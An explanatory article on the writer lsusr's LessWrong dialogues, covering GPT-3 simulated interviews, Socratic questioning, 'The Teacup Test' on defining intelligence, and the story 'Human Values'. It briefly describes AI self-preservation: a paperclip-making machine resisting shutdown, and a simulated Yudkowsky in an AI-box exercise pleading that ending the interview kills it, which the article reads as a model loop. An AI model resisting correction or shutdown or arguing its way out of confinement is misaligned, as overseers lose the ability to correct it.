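# lsusr's dialogues on AI, minds and alignment

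## lsusr and the posts written as dialogues

lsusr is the pen name of a writer on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, who often argues through conversation. Some of the speakers are lsusr's inventions and others are real people. In two posts a language model speaks for one side, in the person of a celebrity. Several of the conversations concern AI directly, above all the question of what counts as a mind.

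EA Forum's *LessWrong*, an encyclopedia-style entry, describes a community blog for improving "epistemic and instrumental rationality", meaning believing what is true and doing what works. LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog whose main writers from November 2006 were the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI and rationality. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in March 2009 and filled it with his own essays, arranged in "sequences" for reading in order.

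lsusr has kept up the custom of sequences. On the forum lsusr groups posts under titles such as Daoism, How to Write and Adversarial Strategy, next to Luna Lovegood, named after a character in Harry Potter, and Bayeswatch, a set of stories about AI. One sequence has the title Dialogues on Rationality. The same profile carries a standing invitation to other members to hold a dialogue with lsusr. With essays and fiction side by side, the tone is not always easy to place. lsusr explains one deadpan reply to a reader as a joke, made "with deliberate obtuseness", and remarks elsewhere that artistic flourishes can be hit-or-miss on the site. The manner is distinctive enough that lsusr has run a competition, with a $500 prize, for writing like lsusr.

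Dialogue is an established form on LessWrong because, as *Dialogue (format)* explains, a conversation between characters who disagree is sometimes the best way to illustrate a concept. Yudkowsky has used the form since 2008. Zack M. Davis's *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024) presents a doorstep argument about alignment theory between the persistent Simplicia and the gloomy Doomimir.

### Four terms from the alignment debate

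AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend. Much of the worry is about world optimizers, systems that choose actions to bring the outside world into a preferred state.

The usual example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. If it is capable enough, it turns everything within reach into paperclips, including people, without any malice. Lsusr grants in a comment that world optimizers could do this by accident, though only "in theory", but disputes that a superintelligent machine has to be a world optimizer.

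Corrigibility is an AI's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off. The paperclip machine has a reason to resist being switched off, since it would then make no more paperclips.

### The posts

In an invented dialogue, lsusr writes every speaker's lines. A recorded dialogue reproduces an exchange between lsusr and a real person, perhaps after editing. In two other posts, which can fairly be called simulated interviews, lsusr wrote the questions and chose from answers generated by GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. In the table below, a post's points are readers' votes for it minus their votes against it.

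| Post | Date | Speakers | Subject | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Zeno walks into a bar" | 4 August 2019 | Invented | No evident link to AI | 56 points, 4 comments |
| Simulated interview with "Elon Musk" | By 1 October 2021 | lsusr and GPT-3 | AI: whether a simulated mind is real | Broadcast on a podcast |
| Simulated interview with "Eliezer Yudkowsky" | About 2021 | lsusr and GPT-3 | Writing and rationality, with an ending about AI | Praise, and complaints about late disclosure |
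| "The Teacup Test" | 8 October 2022 | Invented | AI: minds and optimization | 108 points, 32 comments |
| Series on the next level of rationality | 2023 | lsusr and Yoav Ravid | Method: rationality and how to teach it | 24 comments on part 1 |
| "A Socratic dialogue with my student" | 5 December 2023 | lsusr and a student | Method: Socratic questioning in practice | 37 points, 14 comments |

"The Teacup Test" is the only invented dialogue that clearly bears on AI, and both recorded dialogues matter for their method. The visit to the bar by Zeno of Elea, the ancient Greek philosopher known for his paradoxes of motion, is also invented.

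The forum's own label is a poor guide to this sorting. LessWrong defines the format as fictional conversation about a subject that is not fictional. Yet its index of such posts includes the exchange with the student, which really took place, and leaves out both the Ravid series and the simulated interviews. (The last person to edit the definition, in February 2021, was Yoav Ravid.)

By the forum's standards these are modest successes. Yudkowsky's "The Rocket Alignment Problem" (2018) has 247 points on the same index, and a 2023 debate by Davis about the alignment implications of language models has 271. Votes measure what readers liked, which can include weak arguments. Length probably matters more for anyone weighing the arguments. LessWrong puts the reading time of each of lsusr's two invented dialogues at two minutes, against 15 for "The Rocket Alignment Problem" and 79 for a dialogue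 on AI safety that Yudkowsky published in October 2025. Two minutes is enough for one idea and a few objections, so a character who gives way may have had a better defence that the dialogue didn't include.

### How a recorded dialogue comes about

In autumn 2023 LessWrong gave its members a tool for writing dialogues together. *Announcing Dialogues* describes a post as a monologue, a comment section as open to everybody, and a dialogue as a space for a few invited people. One member opens and titles a dialogue, then invites the others. They write in a shared editor modelled on Google Docs, where they can see each other's sentences as they are typed and draft replies at the same time, or they can write hours apart. The forum's staff advised partners to publish after three or four substantial exchanges and add more later if readers were interested. There were only about ten such dialogues on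 the forum at that point.

The hope behind the dialogue format was that explaining something to one particular person would be easier than explaining it to anyone who might be reading. This seems to have been what attracted lsusr. In the first part of their series, lsusr and Ravid (2023) discuss lsusr's writing, which Ravid often finds hard to follow. lsusr attributes this to being "awful at guessing what readers will and won't understand". In a dialogue, lsusr can ask the other person what they understand. Ravid replies that the usual difficulties have not come up.

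Readers were less sure that they benefited. One of the two participants commented that the tool was a pleasure to use and had let the conversation wander down interesting tangents, but that this might make the result worse to read. The participant had not yet found any dialogue great to read. Another commenter strongly agreed and blamed the wandering. When the participant suggested distilling dialogues afterwards, the commenter replied that the distilled version would hold most of the value for readers, and that producing it would be much like writing an ordinary post. The objection to the format is fair, because a dialogue can clear up the partner's confusions without addressing the different ones a reader may have.

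A recorded dialogue is a real exchange in that two people wrote it in reply to each other, but they also edited it, so it isn't a transcript. Before publication, participants can cut their own remarks, but they can only suggest changes to their partner's words, which the partner accepts or rejects. In the first part of the Ravid series, lsusr tells readers about rejecting an edit that Ravid proposed. The participant who commented on the tool also mentioned that the two had often written notes about the conversation and later deleted them.

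At one point lsusr deliberately tells Ravid something insincere as a teaching device, and Ravid notices. A line in a dialogue, even one under lsusr's own name, is therefore weaker evidence of what lsusr believes than a comment in which lsusr directly answers a question about AI.

### The two simulated interviews

*An interview with an A.I* (Greenberg, 2021), an episode of the *Clearer Thinking* podcast, features lsusr's conversation with a simulated Elon Musk. The conversation opens with an argument the real Musk has made in public. The argument is that video games have gone from two rectangles and a dot to near-photographic worlds in forty years. If they keep improving at any rate, they will become indistinguishable from reality, so the odds that we live in "base reality", the one original world, are one in billions. lsusr replies that the odds are zero for this Musk, because lsusr is simulating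 him, and changes the colour of his sky to prove it.

The simulated Musk then asks whether his universe runs on the Standard Model of particle physics. lsusr explains that it doesn't, because nothing is simulating atoms. A text autocompleter is producing his words, and his world exists only by implication, like Mordor in *The Lord of the Rings*. lsusr also says he has no moral significance because he is a philosophical zombie, a being that behaves as if it were conscious but has no qualia, the felt qualities of experience. When he protests that he has a mind, lsusr answers that it sits in a Chinese room, a reference to John Searle's thought experiment about a man who uses a rule book to produce correct Chinese replies without understanding them. The simulated Musk asks whether that makes him a mere thing, like a dog or an insect, and lsusr ranks him below both: "Dogs and insects are real."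 Soon afterwards he leaves the chat.

The comparison with Mordor is the best part of the exchange because it separates two claims that are easy to confuse. The first, that no physical universe exists behind the text, is plainly true. lsusr asserts the second, that nothing in the process producing the text has experiences, without argument. lsusr also tells the simulated Musk that he could do nothing to prove he is real. If so, his failure to prove it isn't evidence either way. Nor is his distress evidence that he is real, since GPT-3 was continuing a script in which a man learns that he doesn't exist, and a character in that situation would usually be written as distressed.

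The second interview, *I wanted to interview Eliezer Yudkowsky but he's busy so I simulated him instead*, is gentler for most of its length. lsusr and the simulation discuss how to write intelligent characters and whether a writer on rationality should catalogue cognitive biases or teach tools for finding the truth. Some of the answers sound sensible, but others are made up, such as an origin story, set in late 2001, for Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. lsusr also says that self-help is trivially easy for a language model to write, "which is a sign the genre lacks substance". That test has aged badly because it depends on what models could not yet do well at the time.

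At the end, lsusr brings up the AI box, a thought experiment in which a confined AI tries to talk its way out. lsusr asks the simulation to break out of its own confinement, and it answers that lsusr has to kill it. lsusr observes that ending the interview would do that, and the simulation repeats three times that lsusr is killing it. One reader found this "terribly vivid". But near the start of the same interview, the simulation says three times in a row that it is not the real Eliezer Yudkowsky, and GPT-3 fell into similar loops when Greenberg interviewed it, so the plea looks more like a known fault of the model than a sign of fear.

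Many readers admired the interview, but some felt misled. lsusr had at first published it without saying how the answers were produced. After complaints, lsusr explained that GPT-3 had written every line of the simulated Yudkowsky, but that lsusr had generated several versions, sometimes changed the prompt, and kept the good ones. In one discarded passage, Robin Hanson interrupted the conversation. lsusr said that an answer rarely took more than ten attempts and never close to a hundred. Sometimes lsusr kept half an answer and let the model continue from there. One reader, who had been impressed by the conversation's coherence, objected that human intervention had hidden one of GPT-3's worst weaknesses, its inability to stay coherent for long.

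One commenter proposed measuring the human's contribution in bits. If the model's possible continuations are split into two equally likely halves, a person who chooses a half contributes one bit of information, while a person who tosses a coin for it contributes none. Choosing among *n* equally likely options contributes log₂ *n* bits, so a choice among four contributes two. By that measure, lsusr contributed at most about 3.3 bits per answer by picking the best of ten attempts. The simulated Musk took roughly five extra outputs per reply, or about 2.6 bits, and Greenberg, who allowed himself two tries in his own interview with GPT-3, contributed one bit. These amounts are small for a paragraph of text, though they add up over a conversation. They also leave out the prompts, and lsusr thought that rewriting the prompts had mattered more than discarding answers.

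### After 2023

There is no sign of a dialogue by lsusr from 2025 or 2026. The last lsusr entry in LessWrong's index is the conversation with the student from December 2023, though the index has entries by other members as late as April 2026. Since the index has missed several of lsusr's dialogues before, a later one may exist without the label. lsusr was still writing in 2026, including about how language models affect media feeds. The known dialogues that deal directly with AI all predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and GPT-3 is the only language model that appears as a speaker in them.

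## How lsusr uses Socratic questioning

Socratic questioning tests a belief by questioning the person who holds it until the belief's grounds or faults become clear. The name comes from Plato's dialogues, in which Socrates questions people about things they think they know. lsusr explained a version of the method to Yoav Ravid in their series on rationality, which opened on 12 December 2023 with *What is the next level of rationality?* A week earlier, lsusr had posted the conversation with a student, in which lsusr uses the same method on someone much less experienced.

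In the opening part, lsusr and Ravid look for what Yudkowsky's essays left out, and settle on how two people can reason well together. lsusr thinks Socratic dialogue is the tool for this, but often has to teach partners how to hold one first. So they planned the second part as a Socratic dialogue about how to hold a Socratic dialogue.

### Doubt and confidence

In that second part, Ravid starts by describing Socratic questioning as he already knows it, a conversation in which one side keeps challenging the other's claim to knowledge by asking, in effect, "how do you know?" lsusr thinks "just ask questions" is a good enough rule for a beginner, but that a practised questioner may also use a joke, a parable or a flat statement of fact, as long as it serves the same purpose as a question.

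Ravid says that the goal is always to sow some doubt. lsusr disagrees, saying that over-confident people need doubt but under-confident people need confidence. Ravid accepts this and thinks Plato's Socrates neglected to build confidence, though lsusr points out that Plato's works are a selection and may leave out the conversations where he did. lsusr's correction is a good one, because a questioner who can only sow doubt will harm a timid person who happens to be right.

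Ravid also raises a criticism that he credits to the essayist Nassim Taleb, which is that people can know things they can't justify, and Socrates treated knowing and justifying as the same thing. lsusr adds that being able to justify a claim doesn't make it correct. Soon afterwards, lsusr claims to see a pattern in Ravid's reasoning but has trouble putting it into words. Ravid remarks that Socrates would have said lsusr doesn't really know it. lsusr answers, "Socrates was wrong about many things." That reply is fair by Taleb's argument, but anyone whom Socrates or lsusr had stumped could fairly have given it too.

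The pattern, when lsusr finds the words, is that Ravid hears one side of a balance praised and fails to ask about the other.

### The physics students and the unnoticed advice

lsusr used to tutor physics. Students came for help with their homework, and lsusr would ask whether they had been to class, whether they had done the reading, whether they understood how to do the problem and whether they could do it. They said yes every time. Then lsusr told them to do it, and they picked up a pencil, froze and admitted that they didn't know how.

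This is an odd advertisement for questioning, because the four questions drew only confident answers, at least one of them false. An instruction to perform exposed the gap. lsusr draws much the same lesson. Physics makes it easy to test whether someone has a skill, and lsusr asks Ravid how anyone could run such a test on rationality. Ravid says this is an old question on LessWrong and that the forum hasn't made much progress on it.

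lsusr uses Ravid's own case to show why asking people to assess themselves doesn't work. Ravid has said that he often reverses advice, which means considering whether the opposite advice would be better, since someone who is already too cautious may be the keenest reader of advice to be careful. But he notices when he does this and not when he fails to. If he counts only the cases he notices, he will think he does it all the time, whatever the true rate. lsusr then says that Ravid doesn't really have this problem and is only an example, which is hard to reconcile with the diagnosis a few lines earlier.

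Ravid can answer this by comparing himself with other people. He can't see the advice he fails to reverse, but if he hears about as much advice as they do and reverses more of it in total, he must reverse a larger share.

The arithmetic is right, and it refutes the strong version of lsusr's point, that a person's own count is useless. But the other people's totals are hard to get. Ravid knows about his own silent reversals, but he learns of someone else's only if they mention it. Suppose everybody hears 100 pieces of advice, reverses 20 and mentions 5. Ravid will count 20 for himself and 5 for each of his friends, and conclude that he is four times as good at this as people who are exactly like him. He could fix the comparison by counting only the reversals that people put in writing, including his own, and a forum with public comment histories would be a reasonable place to try. Even then,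 an above-average rate could be low.

lsusr makes none of these points. The next line asks whether Ravid has worked out what advantage Socratic dialogue has over the ordinary kind, and his argument, probably the best in the exchange, goes unanswered.

### Leading someone into nonsense

Ravid says that asking him how he knows something is more productive than telling him why he's wrong, "Especially If I'm not wrong!" Both people then examine the question together. lsusr agrees that this is one reason to ask questions, and adds that normal people will deny that they tend to err in some direction if someone tells them so. But if the error is predictable, a questioner can "hack" them by asking leading questions designed to make them talk nonsense. Once they hear themselves doing it, they correct themselves.

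lsusr uses this technique as a substitute for the physics problem, with the nonsense taking the place of the blank page. *Lsusr's Rationality Dojo* (lsusr, 2024) calls it "rhetorical aikido" and reduces it to three steps. The questioner lets someone confidently state a belief the questioner knows is wrong, lets the same person confidently state a second belief that contradicts it, and lets them notice the contradiction. Throughout, the questioner smiles, agrees and keeps quiet about their own beliefs unless asked.

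A contradiction is a weaker check than the answer to a physics problem, which neither tutor nor student chose. It shows that at least one of two beliefs is false, but not which one. lsusr's first step assumes that the questioner already knows, but a mistaken questioner can follow the same steps and talk a cooperative partner out of a true belief. *Socratic Persuasion*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about giving advice by asking questions, puts more weight on the questioner's own mistakes. It argues that an unexpected answer often gives the adviser missing information, which makes it safer to hold strong opinions, provided the adviser can seriously consider being wrong. lsusr's three steps allow for this but don't require it.

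It is also unclear how much the questions themselves contribute. lsusr says that deprogramming someone works best when both people are curious about the subject and earnest about finding the truth. Dillon (1980), in *Curiosity as Non Sequitur*, found a similar pattern in Plato's dialogues, where the most successful teaching episodes involved people who were curious before Socrates questioned them. If curiosity matters this much, success with a willing friend is weak evidence that the method would work on a stubborn opponent.

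### The conversation with the student

lsusr introduces *A Socratic dialogue with my student* as a demonstration of good teaching and lists the techniques. The student, a teenager who takes part in school debates, is the judge of what counts as reasonable. lsusr asks a series of questions instead of announcing what is true, so that he can't simply guess the answer the teacher wants. lsusr avoids volunteering opinions, and drops a subject when he does.

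By lsusr's account, which is at least partly a comic boast, the student abandoned the teachings of his previous teacher, a Marxist, after lsusr demolished her in a debate, not through Socratic questioning. In the comments, though, lsusr agrees with another school debater that a competitor can win tournaments with arguments that any informed person would see are untrue. When teaching Socratic dialogue, lsusr first has to teach people not to give arguments they don't believe.

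The student is preparing to debate whether the US government should forgive all federal student loan debt. He used to think it should, but he changed his mind before the conversation began, so the conversation doesn't change his belief. He knows that lsusr opposes forgiveness and asks why. Instead of answering, lsusr asks him to repeat the arguments that once persuaded him. The student dismisses them as moral arguments without any economic understanding.

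The main shift comes when lsusr recommends effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by comparing what different actions achieve. This praise is unprompted, so lsusr has already bent one of the rules. The student objects that effective altruism seems to require him to give up his life so that others can have his organs. lsusr replies that the student could save more lives by staying alive, calls the organs a distraction, and turns to money. lsusr says that it costs the US government $10 million to save an American life, while public health measures in Africa can save a life for $5,000. Giving $20 to those measures therefore does as much good as $40,000 of federal spending.

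The student agrees, then asks what the American is being saved from. lsusr answers only that the basic idea is to "crunch the numbers".

A reader later pointed out that $10 million looks like the value of a statistical life, which reflects what people will typically pay to reduce their own risk of death. The cost of saving someone can be far lower. The reader cited estimates per life saved of about $600,000 for expanding Medicaid, the public health insurance for low-income Americans, $280,000 for the Clean Air Act and $55,000 for COVID vaccines. On those figures, lsusr's $20 matches between $220 and $2,400 of American spending. Saving lives in Africa is still much cheaper, but the student had accepted a ratio that was too high by a factor of 17 to 180. lsusr thanked the reader for checking.

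The student resists again, more successfully, by saying that such calculation may work for money but not for everything. lsusr asks for a concrete example. The student offers a principle about human rights, and when lsusr asks for a real decision instead, he gives the well-known case of a doctor who could save five patients by killing one healthy person for the organs. lsusr agrees that this would be obviously immoral and asks for a utilitarian reason against it, based only on the consequences. The student suggests that the doctor would lose their licence, so lsusr asks him to suppose there are no licences, as in a war zone. The student then says that the healthy patient might have gone on to save lives, and lsusr replies that the other five might too. When the student runs out of ideas, lsusr supplies the answer that nobody will go to a doctor they expect to murder them. The student replies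 that in a war zone they might have no other doctor, and lsusr concedes that this is fair.

lsusr then moves to deontological ethics, which judges actions by whether they keep to good rules. (The student thought it meant having the best intentions, a guess of just the kind the questions were meant to prevent.) Effective altruists do the sums, lsusr explains, but generally keep to rules such as not killing patients and not stealing the money they give away. After taking time to look for flaws, he says he couldn't object to helping the most people while following what he sees as good rules.

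lsusr has won his agreement, but to a position that includes his objection. He had said that rights limit what calculation can justify, and he ends by accepting calculation within limits. The demand for an example did help him to state the objection properly. What brought him round was an explanation.

In one dialogue, a student says that defending loan forgiveness is like debating whether the sky is blue, a comparison he got from lsusr. lsusr tells him to go outside, look straight up and report the colour. It is night, and the sky is black. lsusr uses this to argue that debate organisers word their motions vaguely enough to be true or false depending on interpretation. The student isn't persuaded, because he thinks the word "all" makes this motion indefensible on any reading.

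lsusr tries another way in. If everyone in a democracy wrongly supported forgiveness, should the government do as they wish? Yes, the student says, since ignoring them would set a dangerous precedent. Then he need only show that a supermajority of voters supports it. He replies that he would fear the implications of that more than the 3.4% inflation rate, and lsusr asks what the rate should be. His intuition is zero, because it seems good for a currency to be worth as much as possible. In that case, lsusr observes, he should want the rate to be negative. He sees it immediately and blames the hour. His reason didn't support his answer, and now he knows that, though neither of them has established what the rate ought to be.

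lsusr and the student come closest to discussing AI when the student asks whether moral consideration should grow with how advanced a thing is. lsusr says yes and would save one person over two cows, but neither of them mentions AI or extends the idea to machines.

### What a real partner adds

One of the two participants in the Ravid series thought such dialogues might need distilling, and a commenter was sure they did. Commenters discussed having a language model write the summaries, with each part linked to the original and the participants approving the result. A distilled version would probably serve readers better for most purposes. But a summary of the student's conversation would likely include the point that one should calculate within moral rules and omit his unanswered question about the $10 million, which is among the most useful lines for anyone checking lsusr's reasoning.

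A real partner can also refuse a premise. lsusr believes that teachers of rationality should "troll" their students, playfully misleading them so that they learn to doubt authority. lsusr demonstrates this on Ravid by announcing that Ravid has convinced lsusr that trolling is unethical. Ravid points out that he can't have convinced lsusr, because he hasn't said anything. In an invented dialogue such as "The Teacup Test", lsusr decides what each character notices. When a character gives way, readers learn where lsusr wanted the argument to go, but very little about whether someone who held the character's view would have had a reply. Recorded dialogues aren't a random sample either, since lsusr picks which ones to post.

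Even a line under lsusr's own name can be hard to interpret. Ravid recalled a lecturer who put one falsehood in every lecture and told the students so. lsusr replied that a teacher who is about to deceive you always lets you know in advance. Taken literally, this is untrue, and it reads like sarcasm. Ravid suggested adding the word "intentionally", but lsusr refused. Ravid then interpreted the line to mean that students should always be on guard, because a teacher may mislead them without meaning to. lsusr confirmed this, but people reading a story can't check their interpretation with its author.

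lsusr has since described this way of writing as an acquired skill. In the contest for writing like lsusr, held in December 2025, prediction markets, where people bet on an outcome, put a probability on lsusr's having written each entry. In the results, published in January 2026, lsusr says that a review of David Chalmers's book *Reality+* felt familiar, like something from lsusr's first two or three years of blogging, "back before I learned how to wield indirection and deliberate ambiguity". The market had given that review 8%. It gave lsusr's real entry, "Human Values", only 23%, while another book review reached 97%. That one was apparently someone else's work, since lsusr congratulated a winner in a comment and handed over a prize. The percentages are a rough measure of style, because the rules allowed people to manipulate the markets, and one entrant had made elaborate plans to do so.

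The remark about indirection comes from a light-hearted post and isn't about any particular dialogue, so it can't show that a given line is ironic. But it does mean readers can't simply assume that a sympathetic character speaks for lsusr. By lsusr's own count, they had been blogging for six years by the time of the contest, so the plainer early phase would have ended around 2022, the year of "The Teacup Test".

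## What the invented speakers argue about minds and optimization

*The Teacup Test*, which lsusr posted in October 2022, is a dialogue between Socrates and Xenophon. Xenophon wants to work on AI alignment because he believes that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) will destroy humanity unless someone stops it. Socrates says he understands "artificial" and "general" but asks what an "intelligence" is, and Xenophon spends the rest of the dialogue trying to define it.

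### Xenophon's definitions

Xenophon's first answer is that an intelligence is a kind of optimizer. Socrates replies that his teacup is an optimizer too, since it keeps his iced tea cold, as he wishes. Xenophon adds that an optimizer must have a choice and act differently in different circumstances. Socrates says the teacup does, because in winter it keeps his tea hot. One reader was reminded of an old joke in which an AI researcher calls the thermos the greatest invention of all time, since it keeps hot things hot and cold things cold, and asks how it knows which to do.

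It doesn't have to know, because one rule covers both seasons. To a good approximation, tea in a cup follows

T(t) = R + (T₀ − R)·e^(−kt)

where T₀ is the tea's starting temperature, R is the temperature of the room and k measures how easily heat gets through the cup. Suppose the gap between tea and room halves every half hour. Iced tea at 5°C in a 25°C room reaches 15°C after half an hour, and hot tea at 85°C in a 15°C room falls to 50°C. The value of k is the same in both cases, so the cup itself has done nothing different.

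Xenophon objects that the teacup is passive, while an intelligence must act on its environment. Socrates points to yogis who do nothing, and whom people revere as gods for it. Xenophon then says that an intelligence needn't act as long as it has the choice. Socrates picks up a rock and says it is an intelligent rock that chooses never to do anything. Xenophon insists that any intelligent being would try to escape from a box. Socrates replies that yogis put themselves in boxes, which they call monasteries.

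Xenophon derives from this what he calls the "belief-value uncertainty principle". A motionless yogi may want to do nothing and be good at it, or may want to do a great deal and be very bad at it, and his actions fit both descriptions. Xenophon concludes that intelligence must be an internal characteristic.

He gives in too easily. An hour of stillness fits both descriptions, but other observations can help tell them apart. One commenter pointed out that most yogis communicate a good deal before they fall silent, and that a yogi would try to go on being a yogi if someone interfered with him. Another noted that even a yogi has to feed himself. One can always say that the rock wants to do exactly what rocks do, but this predicts nothing beyond what physics already predicts.

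Xenophon's next definition is something that optimizes its environment according to an internal model of the world. Socrates says that the teacup's model is its own temperature, and that its value function, the score by which a system ranks outcomes, is the absolute distance from room temperature. He doesn't say whether the cup is supposed to raise or lower this number. By the equation above, the distance always falls. If the goal is to lower it, the cup works against Socrates, who wants his tea cold, and if the goal is to raise it, the cup always fails.

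Socrates then imagines a machine with artificial skin that feels the cup's temperature, adds ice if the cup is cold and lights a fire under it if it's hot. (A reader asked whether lsusr had this backwards, but the teacup is supposed to keep cold things cold and hot things hot.) Xenophon says the machine isn't intelligent, because Socrates hard-coded what it does. Socrates replies that intelligence would then depend on whether somebody designed the thing, and that people wouldn't be intelligent if the gods had designed them to obey them.

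Xenophon protests that this isn't what he meant, and he has a good case. The argument against calling the machine intelligent is that its designer did all the thinking in advance. A commenter recommended François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which takes account of the knowledge a system's creator has built in. If gods designed people who could learn games the gods had never heard of, those people would still be intelligent.

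Xenophon starts again without the words "intelligent" and "optimizer". He defines a Bayesian agent as something that uses its sensory inputs to form a probability distribution over models of the world, and then acts according to a value function. Socrates says that his teacup qualifies, but gives no reason. The best one available is probably that the cup gives a single model, M, a probability of 1. Bayes' rule says how evidence E should change that probability:

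P(M | E) = P(E | M)·P(M) / P(E)

If P(M) is 1, it stays 1 whatever the evidence, so the teacup would be a Bayesian that never learns. Xenophon could exclude it by requiring at least two models and evidence that shifts probability between them. A spam filter might still meet that standard, but this only means the standard is low.

Xenophon's last attempt at a definition is "systems that would adapt their policy" if their actions affected the world differently. Socrates replies only "Teacup test." Xenophon asks whether the whole field of AI alignment is bunk because intelligence isn't a meaningful concept. Socrates says "Maybe. Bye!" and Xenophon calls after him that he was joking.

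### Testing the argument

The argument can be put in five steps:

1. People should work on AI alignment because an artificial intelligence may destroy humanity.
2. This warning has a clear meaning only if someone can define "intelligence".
3. A good definition must leave out teacups and include people, even people who sit still.
4. Every definition that Xenophon offers fails to do this.
5. So intelligence may not be a meaningful concept, and AI alignment may have no subject.

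Step 5 wouldn't follow even if the other steps were true, since Xenophon may just be bad at definitions. Step 4 is also doubtful, because his last definition seems to exclude the teacup. One reader imagined a world in which ice heats tea and fire cools it. The machine with the artificial skin would keep adding ice to cold cups there and ruin them. Another reader made the same argument about the teacup, which passes heat to its contents by the same physical laws whatever the weather and whoever owns the tea.

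Someone replied that this depends on how you describe the cup's policy. If the policy is "get hotter", it changes to "get colder" when the air cools. But "get hotter" is a single action, and a policy is a rule that covers many circumstances. A cup that warms in warm air and cools in cool air follows one rule throughout. Xenophon's definition is about what happens when the same action starts to have a different effect.

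Some less fragile examples show how much the definitions differ.

| Requirement | Teacup | Thermostat | Chess program | Language model run as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves differently in different circumstances | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shifts probability between models of the world | No | No | Not usually, since the whole board is visible | Often, in effect |
| Changes its policy when its actions have new effects | No | No | Only if it gets the new rules | Often, if it receives the results |

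If an electrician mistakenly connects a thermostat to a cooler, the thermostat switches the cooler on when the room gets cold and keeps it on as the room gets colder. A chess program is a harder case. If the rules change so that the player who gives checkmate loses, a program that searches through possible moves will play quite differently once a programmer enters the new rule, but one that relies on a trained network may need retraining first. A language model run as an agent chooses an action, such as a command to a computer, reads the result and chooses again. If a command does the opposite of what it usually does, the result can lead the model to try another. The same model can't do this when it answers a single question without feedback.

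The last definition sorts these systems better than Socrates admits, but it doesn't specify where a system ends, and he could have used that gap. The chess network meets the definition if retraining counts as adapting, and so does the thermostat if the engineer who redesigns it counts as part of it. The teacup then meets it too, because a potter who learned that thick walls made tea cool faster would make thin ones. One commenter came close to this point in saying that the optimization pressure in a teacup is the process that created it. Xenophon needs to add that the system must do its own adapting, and to say over what period.

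### Whether the danger depends on the definition

The strongest objection in the comments is to step 2. A commenter argued that intelligence is a matter of degree, so a teacup may have slightly more of it than a rock and far less than GPT-3. The commenter added that, in any case, people fear that someone will build a machine that kills everyone, and they have some idea of how that might happen. If the worry is that badly made chairs will collapse, a debate about whether stools are chairs is a distraction.

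This is right, but people know a good deal about why chairs collapse, and they can find out more by sitting on them. People disagree much more about which features would make an AI system dangerous. Another commenter asked people who worry about AGI which qualities of intelligent agents worry them most, and why. The commenter's example, that larger language models kept making simple logical mistakes, is out of date, but the question is still reasonable.

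One answer, given almost in passing in the comments, is that humans can adopt nearly any goal as a means to another, whereas a teacup that must win a chess match or die will die. The replies were mostly jokes, such as that people procrastinate and that the teacup is immune to blackmail. Still, this criterion is more useful than any of Xenophon's because it allows for degrees and relates to danger. A thermostat has one goal and can cope with an open window. A chess program can beat a strong opponent, but only at chess. An agent built on a language model can attempt a wide range of tasks and look for ways around obstacles its designers didn't foresee, which makes it harder to contain.

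Another commenter accepted Socrates's conclusion about the teacup but kept the concept anyway. On this view, intelligence and optimization are the same thing, and anything that affects the world is an optimizer. Every teacup is then perfectly aligned with the purpose of being a teacup, which the commenter admits is a tautology. Whether it is aligned with the drinker's purposes is a real question, since it may spill or break into sharp pieces. This explains alignment without defining intelligence, but it gives no reason to worry more about AGI than about teacups. Another reader's remark is more helpful on that point. This reader felt very confused and couldn't define intelligence in a way that passed the teacup test, but was more afraid of a broken human, who might shoot, than of a broken teacup.

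The dialogue therefore refutes some wordings of the concept, but not the concept itself. lsusr may have intended a narrower criticism. In a comment, lsusr objects to an argument that treats machine learning, artificial intelligence and world optimizers as the same thing by definition, and Xenophon's first answer partly does this. But the teacup example can only show that some optimizers aren't intelligent, which is compatible with every intelligence being an optimizer. lsusr's objection needs an example of an intelligence that doesn't optimize the world, and the yogi is the only candidate in the dialogue.

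lsusr's Bayeswatch stories contain a better one. In the first, a character describes a machine that receives the prices of components and returns a design. It understands how the solar system works but has no concept of an outside world. lsusr quotes the passage in another comment to illustrate a stateless intelligence. An invented machine can make the idea clear, though it can't show that anybody could build one.

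### "Human Values"

lsusr returned to invented dialogue in December 2025 with *Human Values*, the contest entry that lsusr posted under the name Maitreya. LessWrong's index of dialogues doesn't include it, but the first half is a conversation about AI between a postdoctoral researcher, Timothy, and his colleague Qianyi, who says she has solved the alignment problem.

Timothy says that to do that, Qianyi would need to build a superintelligent world optimizer and align it with humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's term for what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Timothy objects that CEV is undefined because people disagree about everything. Timothy adds that people misreport what they want and believe, so there is no observable truth about their preferences, and that a superintelligence could manipulate a person into giving whatever signal it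 was looking for. Qianyi replies each time that she has solved the problem, but she never explains how.

The first objection is hasty, since some disagreements would disappear if people knew more, such as Timothy's example of people who believe in underground lizard people. The other objections are serious, but Timothy drops them. His evidence that Qianyi has succeeded is that she never jokes and that he has never known her to be wrong. He then persuades himself that the machine should be switched on, while she mostly nods or looks out of the window. He says that every second of delay puts tens of thousands of stars permanently out of reach and lets two people die whom the machine might have saved. He adds that somebody else might build a superintelligence that ignores CEV. He tells her to turn the machine on, and she presses Enter.

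Timothy's figures don't justify his hurry. At two deaths a second, 172,800 people would die during a day spent checking Qianyi's work. If a mistake would kill all eight billion people alive, the check is worth the delay if it lowers the chance of that mistake by more than about one in 46,000. The stars matter even less, because a day's delay at 50,000 a second loses about four billion, and the Milky Way alone has at least 100 billion. A rival could justify haste, but only if Timothy had some reason to think one was close.

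The second half, set "Many Aeons Later", is a mock essay that explains the contest as a plot to create the universe retroactively. It argues that most people live in simulated worlds, so readers probably do too. A superintelligence made by humans must be running the simulation, or it would have no reason to simulate so many humans. Yet the world is neither a heaven nor a hell, so the machine isn't optimizing it for or against human values. According to the essay, the machine did what its makers asked, and they lived happily ever after. But to work out their coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), it had to simulate a great many people, including us.

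The only commenter called this hindsight bias and religious doctrine. They argued that nobody can observe other possible worlds, so such deductions rest mostly on a sense of what seems elegant, which in humans tends towards wishful thinking. They hoped the post was a test of whether LessWrong would call out nonsense from a respected member. Such a test would fit lsusr's defence of trolling as a way to teach.

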